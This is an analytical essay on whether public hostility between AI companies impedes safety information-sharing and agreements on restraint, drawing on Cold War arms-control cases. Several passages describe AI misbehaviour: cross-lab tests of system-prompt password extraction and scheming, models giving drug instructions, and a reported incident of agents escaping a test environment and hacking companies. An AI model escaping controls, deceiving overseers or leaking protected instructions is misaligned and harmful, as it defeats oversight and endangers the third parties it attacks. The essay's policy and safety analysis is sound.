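All four cases concern known talks, but mistrust may do more damage by keeping talks from starting. Deborah Larson, a political scientist, argued in *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997) that the United States and the Soviet Union missed several chances to restrain their rivalry because neither believed the other. She counted an opportunity as missed only if both sides had wanted an agreement and a plausible, limited change in events would have been enough to bring it about.

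American hostility toward the Soviet Union may have hindered disarmament in 1955. In May, the Soviet Union accepted large parts of a Western disarmament plan, including limits on troop numbers. Four months later, the United States put its own earlier proposals on hold. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles took Soviet concessions for weakness or deceit. But the Soviet government had itself admitted that inspectors might be unable to find hidden nuclear weapons, so even an American who trusted the Soviets might have hesitated.

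Historians know far more about a missed opportunity in January 1986, because Savranskaya and Blanton could use records from both sides. Gorbachev proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. Some American officials wanted to call this a publicity stunt, but Reagan refused, writing in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". His allies and much of his own government opposed abolition, and his reply to Gorbachev pursued only the part about medium-range missiles. Gorbachev had learned at Geneva that Reagan also wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, but he always believed that the West had dismissed his plan as propaganda.

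But the suspicious officials were partly right. The plan came from the Soviet General Staff, where some members expected the Americans to refuse and hoped to use the refusal as propaganda. One general recalled that if the Americans accepted, the Soviet Union would benefit from its larger conventional forces. Gorbachev was sincere about the proposal but some of its drafters were not, so neither trust nor distrust fully fit the situation.

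The obvious objection to Larson's approach is that nobody can observe an agreement that did not happen. Historians have to imagine such agreements, and those who believe in trust will imagine more of them. If an official never drafted a proposal because he assumed the enemy would reject it, there may be no document to find. Bad agreements that suspicion prevented may also have left no record, so the missing evidence does not favour either side.

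Four well-known cases cannot show how much villain framing usually matters, because a leader's language never changed while everything else stayed the same. They can still rule out some strong claims. Reagan and Bush both reached agreements with governments they had called evil, so harsh words do not make agreement impossible. Reagan also found in 1984 that friendly words are not enough to produce one. Beyond that, the evidence is thin. Harsh words plausibly did damage in Iran's case, because the cooperation was informal, depended on a few officials who had staked their reputations on it, and had no treaty to hold it in place. But Iran still offered help that spring, and in North Korea's case the same words mattered less than the uranium.

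### Where AI companies differ from states

When Andropov raged at Reagan in September 1983, American diplomats in Moscow read his statement line by line and reported that the missile proposals still stood. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, did similar work in Washington for 24 years. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has anyone at the other company whose job is to distinguish its leader's temper from his policy. Employees have friends at rival companies, but those friends have no authority to carry proposals. Of the four cases, Iran and the United States may therefore be the closest to the AI companies, since they also lacked embassies in each other's countries.

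Arms control also involved a small, fixed group of parties. Two governments held nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, so the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty mattered even though France and China refused to sign it. A pact among today's frontier developers would have to allow for companies that don't exist yet, including any their own employees might leave to start. But states change leaders. Reagan faced four Soviet general secretaries and reached an agreement with the last. Altman and Amodei have no terms of office, and a grudge between founders can last as long as they stay in charge.

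Missiles are large enough for satellites to photograph and inspectors to count. Soviet officials could show that they had destroyed 239 SS-23s, whatever Americans thought of their character. A developer that promises not to train a more capable model has no comparable way to show that it has kept its promise, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more copies. An agreement between developers therefore has to rely more on trust, which gives villain framing more opportunity to do harm than it had in 1987.

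The governments that Bush called an "axis of evil" had to consider whether he would use military force against them. American AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't face that threat from each other, and the courts and the government can impose a rule on both. The Cold War cases apply more directly to the United States and China, which have embassies and armies and are subject to no higher authority. However, the two countries cannot yet count each other's most capable models as they count missiles.

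## Whether hostile AI companies still share safety information

When the early emails of OpenAI's founders came out in court in November 2024, they angered Nando de Freitas, who had spent more than a decade at DeepMind and had reported directly to Hassabis. He called most of their content about DeepMind "absolute rubbish". He wrote that DeepMind had opened its labs to "all these people, especially Elon" and that "they abused our openness", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024).

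Suspicion of this kind could end sharing. Someone who shows visitors round a laboratory, and later learns that they thought its head might become a dictator, will probably show the next visitors less. But de Freitas did not say that DeepMind had stopped sharing, and the emails were private until the lawsuit, so their language can't have made DeepMind more secretive before then. He also didn't explain what the abuse was, and he may have resented the founding of a rival laboratory more than anything its founders wrote. He concluded that AI development should be more open. He had reason to defend his old colleagues, though by then he worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's most important partner, and had little to gain from attacking OpenAI's founders.

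### The Frontier Model Forum

The main private channel for safety information is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed an agreement to share information about risks from the most capable models, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

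Under the agreement, members can warn each other about flaws in models, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data, and about signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model. They can also report dangerous abilities, such as skill at developing biological weapons, attacking computer networks or operating without human control. Sharing is voluntary, and at first only members could take part. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

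The Forum had already tried this on a small scale. It helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful work. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

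The Forum has a reason to describe its own work as a success, and it did not reveal how many warnings members had exchanged, who had sent them or how quickly. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. In June 2026 the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that all six members were party to the agreement (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). So neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had left the agreement after that winter's insults, though a company can remain party to a voluntary agreement without sharing anything.

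### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond exchanging warnings and tested each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models used in ChatGPT at the time.

In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it, for example by asking for a poem whose first letters spelled it out. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. OpenAI also found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. On tests for scheming, in which a model might deceive people in pursuit of a goal, Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, and Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse.

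Anthropic found none of the models seriously misaligned. But Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that Anthropic also judged o3 to be better aligned than its own models. Each company published results in which its rival did better, which it probably would not have done if it had only wanted to embarrass the other.

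OpenAI and Anthropic gave practical reasons for the exercise, and a company could act on either one even if it thought badly of its partner. OpenAI wrote that the exercise let it see its models in unfamiliar situations and re-examine some of its own tests. Anthropic's researchers said that "no single research team" can explore all the many ways to design this kind of test, as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

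The two companies were also in a commercial dispute at the time. On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool before the launch of GPT-5 (Crouse 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI replied that such access was normal for comparing models and improving safety. Anthropic still promised to keep access open "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. On 27 August the companies published their test results together.

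This is the best evidence that rivals can protect safety work from a dispute. But the dispute was over a specific breach of contract and came before the harshest known insults of 2026, so it doesn't show that the companies could have done the same in the week Amodei's memo leaked.

OpenAI called the exercise a "pilot" and wrote about making "future iterations" easier, but neither company has announced another round. The first round also revealed less than some accounts suggest. According to OpenAI's report, the models tested were already public, although Goldman wrote in March 2026 that the companies had tested each other's models before release. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared.

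Hostility could explain why there has been no second round of testing, but the companies may also have less need of one. OpenAI suggested that independent evaluators, such as the American and British government institutes, could help standardise this kind of testing. According to Meserole, many frontier developers now have voluntary arrangements with the US government. These let a company get an outside opinion on its model without showing anything to a competitor.

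### The joint warning about cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies posted almost identical texts, and each put its own name first.

Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They wrote that the public was in no immediate danger and that newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, did not share the weaknesses. Both also decided to move their own systems to those standards sooner, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

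The companies did not say whether they showed each other their findings. They may have, or each may have told only the government, which could then compare the two sets. That arrangement would suit companies that distrust each other, since each would have to trust only the government with its secrets.

Secrecy about the methods probably had more to do with danger than with rivalry. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two attacks found by the company's researchers. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither threatened any system in use. The December findings concerned cryptography that people rely on, so a detailed account could have helped attackers.

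*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) called the joint statement "rare". The statement is stronger evidence that the companies can coordinate a public warning than that they share information with each other. Even so, they had to agree on the wording, the timing and what to leave out, and each had to rely on the other not to publish first and take the credit. Whether or not they intended this, they also avoided an argument about who had found the weaknesses first by keeping the dates secret.

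### Whether sharing fell after the insults

Lining up the known cooperation with the quarrels described earlier gives this sequence:

| Date | Hostility | Sharing or joint warning |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | | Forum members sign their agreement |
| August 2025 | Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access to Claude | The two companies publish tests of each other's models |
| February 2026 | Super Bowl advertisements; Amodei's memo | The Forum reports on its first year of sharing |
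| March 2026 | The memo leaks; more private insults become public | |
| April 2026 | Altman complains about how rivals speak of OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly share evidence of distillation |
| June 2026 | Amodei explains that he left people he did not trust | All six members are still party to the Forum's agreement |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 others warn of cyberattacks |
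| September 2026 | | OpenAI describes safety work with Anthropic and Google |
| December 2026 | | Joint statement on cryptography |

The Forum's February report mostly covers the months before the Super Bowl advertisements, so it can't show whether sharing continued after them. In August the companies signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) added that neither of the other companies immediately responded to requests for comment, so this account comes only from OpenAI.

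Publicly visible cooperation therefore continued through the worst of the insults and increased from August. In 2025 each company examined the other's models and published the faults it found, but in 2026 they mostly issued warnings to other people. This is easier because neither company has to expose a weakness of its own.

The insults' effect on sharing is hard to measure because the danger from AI was also increasing. Meserole told Congress that the latest models could find unknown software flaws by themselves, and companies have more reason to share discoveries that are more alarming. Sharing could therefore have increased overall even if the insults discouraged it. OpenAI and Anthropic might have run a second round of tests if their leaders had been on better terms.

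Most of the evidence that could settle this is private. Researchers can message friends at other companies without leaving a public record, and nobody announces a warning they decided not to send. The Forum could help by publishing how many warnings each pair of members exchanged every month and how long after a discovery they sent them, without describing the flaws. If warnings between OpenAI and Anthropic had dropped after the memo leaked on 4 March, but warnings between each company and Google had not, that would be good evidence that the hostility did harm.

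### Antitrust law and other reasons to keep quiet

Companies on good terms may also hesitate to share safety information, because agreements between competitors can violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. For most others, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

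*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that legal uncertainty can deter companies even from work that a court would probably allow. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission added to the uncertainty by withdrawing guidelines that had described "safety zones" for collaboration. Anthropic has asked for more clarity. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models, though OpenAI did not give that reason.

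The legal risk depends on what companies share. A warning about a jailbreak is fairly easy to defend, and the Forum's lawyers have evidently found a way to allow it. Access to an unreleased model is riskier, since it could show a competitor what is about to be released and how good it is. Felstead considers an agreement to pause development one of the hardest cases, because it restricts output. Antitrust law is therefore a good explanation for the lack of joint tests before release, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have not announced another test of released models, since they have already done one without any known legal trouble.

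The companies' spokespeople differ in their views of the law. Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to work together on safety. Meserole, whose organisation represents all three, asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. They may disagree because they have different activities in mind. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have also sought a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, which goes far beyond exchanging warnings.

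In Congress, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed something much narrower, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) argued that a bill could stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. A 2015 law set a useful precedent by exempting companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. If Congress passed a similar exemption for AI and companies still didn't share more, that would suggest they had been using antitrust law mostly as an excuse.

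Concern about trade secrets also discourages sharing. A good safety test can reveal what its designers have learned about training models, and broad access to a model makes it easier to copy. Anthropic's complaint about OpenAI's engineers was partly that they used Claude to help build a competing product. Companies may also worry about lawsuits, since a written warning to a rival could later prove that the sender knew about a flaw in its own model. Meserole asked the government to clarify when it might have to disclose sensitive information that companies volunteer. In the case of cryptography, each additional person who knows the method could leak it.

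These obstacles apply to friendly companies as well as hostile ones. Amodei trusts Hassabis and distrusts Altman, yet what OpenAI called the "first major cross-lab exercise" of this kind paired Anthropic with OpenAI, not with Google DeepMind. The exercise didn't require good relations between chief executives. The researchers may have found it easy to work together because several of Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI.

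### Why a company might warn a rival it dislikes

Lehane compared the companies' work to the airline industry, in which competitors help each other on safety. Helping is in each airline's own interest, because passengers frightened by one airline's crash may stop flying altogether.

The same could be true of AI. If one model can't solve a customer's problem, a competitor can show that its own model does better, and the customer switches. Serious accidents are rare, so it is much harder for a competitor to prove that its model would not have caused one. After an accident, the customer may give up on AI instead of switching, and the government may impose rules on every company. A large enough disaster would leave no customers to compete for. Companies therefore have a reason to share safety findings while they guard everything that makes their products better.

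Suppose a developer discovers a flaw that gives its rival a 2% chance of a serious accident. If the public would blame the whole industry, the accident would cost the developer 100 units in lost business. A warning that removed the risk would be worth 0.02 × 100 = 2 units to the developer. If sending the warning gave away an advantage worth 1 unit, the developer should send it, whatever it thinks of its rival.

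Now suppose some customers would blame only the rival and switch to the developer, bringing in 60 units. The accident would then cost the developer only 40 units. The warning would be worth 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 units, and the developer would do better not to give it.

Villain framing could make the second case more likely. A company that has persuaded customers that its rival is uniquely careless can expect to gain more of them when the rival has an accident. This is an inference, since nobody has measured how customers would react, but it suggests that such framing could discourage sharing even if nobody at either company disliked the other. The effect should be smallest for catastrophes, because a disaster that frightened the whole public would hurt every developer.

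The Forum's agreement fits this argument fairly well. It focuses on dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, where one company's failure could damage every company. But the Forum drew up the agreement's scope with lawyers, who had their own reasons to keep it narrow.

Some safety research also improves the product, which gives developers less reason to share it. For example, customers notice when a model refuses a harmless request, so a developer that learns how to make its model refuse only harmful ones has a better product to sell.

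Companies that are willing to share safety findings may still spend too little on safety, and so produce too few findings. Each company pays the full cost of its own precautions, while its competitors get part of the benefit from a safer reputation for AI.

### Cooperation against a common outsider

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they were exchanging detection methods and evidence of violations through the Frontier Model Forum to stop Chinese developers from copying their models by distillation. This is one of the clearest examples of the three companies working together that year. The account comes from *Frontier Model Forum*, a guide for business customers that relays Bloomberg's reporting, so its details warrant some caution.

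The companies may only be cooperating because they now see a rival in China as the villain instead of one in San Francisco. Companies that accuse each other of dishonesty can still agree about an outsider, especially one that threatens their income. Sharing evidence about fake accounts protects their products whether or not it makes anyone safer, so it is a weak test of whether they would share a finding that helped a competitor.

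Meserole told Congress that distillation is also a safety problem, because it can transfer a model's abilities to a copy without its safeguards. If someone releases that copy openly, criminals can use it. This danger exists even if the person who made the copy isn't malicious, but Meserole also framed it as a threat from "foreign rivals" whose governments could use the copies against the United States.

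The American companies signed the Forum's information-sharing agreement almost a year before Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts, so they did not need a Chinese villain to start sharing. The agreement covered jailbreaks and dangerous abilities from the beginning. The focus on China may have made the later cooperation easier to defend in Washington. The Banks–Schiff proposal put Chinese data extraction alongside loss of control and biological threats.

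It could also make wider cooperation harder. The Forum can't give methods for detecting fake accounts to the companies accused of creating them. Warning those companies about a jailbreak could still be worthwhile, because a trick that gets an American model to explain how to make a weapon might also work on a Chinese one. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to open in September could carry such a warning, if they decide that a jailbreak counts as an incident.

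## Whether hostile AI companies can agree on standards and restraint

A company gives up little by warning a rival about a dangerous flaw, but it can lose customers, investors and its competitive position by slowing development. OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to slow down in certain circumstances, years before they began insulting each other in public. The value of those promises depended partly on what each company thought of its rivals.

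### Promises that depend on the rival

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when Amodei still worked there. The company wrote that it feared the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It said that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It planned to settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

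Outsiders can use published results to argue about whether a rival is close to AGI, but OpenAI judges whether that rival has the right values. If OpenAI's leaders regard the rival as a villain, it fails that test by definition. Such a rival would look more alarming as it got closer to AGI, so OpenAI would feel the strongest urge to race when it had promised to stop.

In 2018, DeepMind was an obvious candidate for a rival that OpenAI might stop to help. OpenAI's founders had feared that DeepMind's head might create a dictatorship. By September 2026, Dave Karpf, a long-standing critic of technology executives' manifestos, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that he thought Anthropic was winning the race. Altman had called Anthropic's advertising dishonest that February. He later offered to slow down alongside Anthropic, a much smaller commitment than stopping to help it.

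OpenAI's promise to help a rival could fail even without hostility. If several developers are neck and neck, none of them may have a better-than-even chance of success, and OpenAI would have to choose which one to help. Investors might also object, as Amodei feared when he wanted the Microsoft contract to protect the clause. OpenAI could make the promise more reliable by replacing "value-aligned" with things a rival can do, such as passing agreed tests, but it might then help a rival that passed the tests and meant harm.

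Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to holding back any of its own models that it could not make safe enough, even if it had to do so alone. The 2026 revision dropped the commitment to hold back alone. Goldman attributed this to competitive pressure, which may be the whole explanation, since a company that held back alone would lose customers to its rivals even if it admired them all.

Distrust, though, means a developer gives up more by keeping the same promise. A developer that thinks its rivals are careful can pause for six months while they continue and lose only money. One that thinks they are reckless also expects the world to be less safe while it waits, and Amodei's view of OpenAI that winter was close to this. Competition is a separate reason to keep going, and it would be just as strong for Anthropic if the only developer ahead were Google DeepMind, whose head Amodei trusts.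 Distrust would give Anthropic little reason to continue in that case.

Without a commitment to hold back alone, Anthropic could still hold back if other developers did. Whether it does then depends on what it expects them to do, as in the assurance game.

### From the employees' letter to the White House

In the summer of 2026 the companies started asking for restraint together. On 2 June President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release, 17 months after he revoked Biden's order on AI, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Two days later Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, then asked for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research,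 according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed later that month. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than the press reported. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, who had suggested the walkout from OpenAI that produced Anthropic. The chief scientist of Meta's AI division, several senior people at Google and Amodei also signed. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

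The signatories wanted the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. They did not ask any company to slow down, or say when anyone should use the tools. They blamed the race on "intense competitive pressure" that affects every company and country, rather than on any particular developer, which probably made it easier for people from rival companies to sign the same statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need to coordinate. Employees who had privately worried about the pace could now see that their counterparts at other companies worried too, and knew that those counterparts could see the same about them.

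In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

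The second reason gave Amodei an opening to attack OpenAI, but he didn't take it. He wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. Seven months earlier, he had treated a single Pentagon contract as proof of the true character of OpenAI's leaders.

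Amodei proposed three steps:

- **Outside evaluators:** each frontier developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this alone.
- **Coordination among democracies:** developers agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some of this would need government help to be legal.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

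ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how he ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Joint rules on testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe, with outsiders confirming it, rather than halting training.

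The replies came within nine hours, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. At 12:30 Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed "working through". Altman also said that OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators and did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

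On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Musk's xAI thus accepted the same safety standard as Anthropic, which he had called "evil" in February. The one-page accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as "morally binding". The signatories accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei called the accord "a start", but none of the signatories agreed to slow down.

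The accord required little trust among its signatories. Each company promised to police itself, so another company's broken promise would hurt it only if it led to an accident that damaged them all. In that respect, the accord resembles the easy agreements between Washington and Beijing.

### The November plan and what has followed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and government power over the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version on itself, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei still rejected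 a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first.

By early December the commitments stood like this:

| Who | Endorsed | Undertook to do | Known steps since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Tools for pacing AI | Nothing themselves | |
| Anthropic | Pacing, first by agreement and then by law | Admit evaluators | Evaluators at work; 14-day wait; signed the accord |
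| OpenAI | Pacing; a federal framework | Admit evaluators; no share sale in 2026 | Signed the accord |
| Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's essay | Nothing specific | Google signed the accord |
| xAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific | Signed the accord |

Anthropic's 14-day wait is the only item in the table that directly slows AI development, and Anthropic can cancel it at any time. The wait is also a small exception to the revised safety policy, because Anthropic is waiting without a promise that anyone else will. A company can evidently hold back for two weeks while competing with rivals it distrusts, but this example doesn't show whether it could do so for three months.

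The other companies have broken no promise by carrying on. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, 17 days after Altman had agreed to pace the frontier. But Berkowitz wrote at the time that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. Without a defined pace, nobody can say whether the launch exceeded it.

### Objections to the rules and objections to their author

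Some critics thought the companies wanted rules for the wrong reasons. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote on 12 September, everyone would know that their appeal had only been an attempt at regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep competitors out. Days later he suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

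Sacks proposed a real test, which most accusations of bad faith lack, but it's a poor one because a cynical company and a sincere company afraid of being overtaken would both fail it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a company is sincere, and that a sincere company would have a 0.9 chance of refusing to slow down without a law. If the company refuses, the observer's estimate that it is sincere should fall only to 0.27/0.97, or about 0.28, whereas Sacks treated the refusal as proof of bad faith. However, Altman had said that OpenAI could act on safety before Congress did, so he can't blame all of a delay on the lack of a law.

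The charge of regulatory capture is partly an objection to the rules themselves, because audits and resident evaluators are expensive and large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. Anyone can test this objection by checking which companies a bill covers. Amodei's plan applies to frontier developers, so a startup would be exempt until it reached the frontier. It would then face costs that today's leaders did not face while they were growing.

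Karpf mixed the two kinds of objection more openly. He thought all three of Amodei's steps were potentially good ideas, and his best criticism was about the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replied that those supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he argued, evaluators would sit beside Anthropic employees who earn several times as much, and would eventually apply for jobs there. He compared the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. Someone who trusted Amodei completely could make the same criticism, and a law could address it by giving evaluators public funding and legal powers.

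Karpf also objected to Amodei as the author. He granted that Amodei has a conscience, which he would not say of Altman or Musk, but argued that the proposals all benefited Anthropic and that Amodei would revise them if they got in the company's way. He also wrote that nobody could read the essay neutrally, since readers who think Amodei is "*the good AI guy*" will see responsible leadership and those who think he is a huckster will see more hucksterism. If that is right, years of moral claims by AI companies about themselves and each other have made their proposals harder to judge on the merits, which is close to reactive devaluation.

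Others voiced similar suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted regulation but did not want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the November plan.

Amodei's interests are a reason to read his proposal closely, and the evidence that it favors Anthropic is mixed. A company seeking protection would probably ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and for immunity from lawsuits if it complied. Amodei instead wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed, and he says that obeying it should not protect a company from liability. But he also wants the government to require evaluators that Anthropic already has, which would cost its competitors more than it would cost Anthropic. Karpf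 could not take Amodei's position on state law and liability into account, because he wrote two months before Amodei set it out.

Readers can distrust an author and still judge the text on its merits, as the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. He also rejected its main justification for competing, the "race to the top", in which a careful leading company pushes others to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks the practices at the top are "still woefully inadequate", and that Anthropic therefore speeds up the race without making it safe enough. He still strongly agreed with Amodei on state laws and liability.

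### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

On 25 November the argument shifted from the rules to Anthropic's ultimate goals. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) described a clash over whether people should ever cede control to superintelligent AI. Some people at Anthropic reportedly believed that advanced AI could eventually take over decisions from humans. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and that Altman warned against losing "agency and control".

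Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it do a job such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his own earlier remarks. He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI and also a competitor, sided with Amodei.

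In public, these men hardly disagreed, since all of them wanted humans to stay in charge. They quarreled over what Anthropic secretly or eventually wanted, which no test result or contract could settle. The concern is legitimate. If people who build a very powerful technology think it should one day govern, the public has good reason to ask about it, and Amodei's distinction leaves hard cases in between, such as an AI that allocates hospital beds. But the opinions of some employees are weak evidence of a company's plans.

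The dispute may have hurt the case for restraint more than it hurt relations between the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic still issued their joint warning about cryptography ten days later, though they had presumably been preparing it for some time. A legislator who now thinks of Amodei as someone who would let machines rule may be less willing to accept his proposal for a limit on the pace of AI development, even though that limit would keep humans more involved in building AI. Nobody has measured whether legislators reacted that way.

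### Money, China and the White House

The other obstacles would remain even if the chief executives got along. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company went public in November, and a listed company that slows down has to justify this to shareholders who may have bought in expecting fast growth. Altman postponed OpenAI's public offering because he thought the company could do its safety work better if it stayed private. That is a bigger sacrifice than a post on X, though OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who want growth as well. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI, so a slowdown would also affect governments and pension savers.

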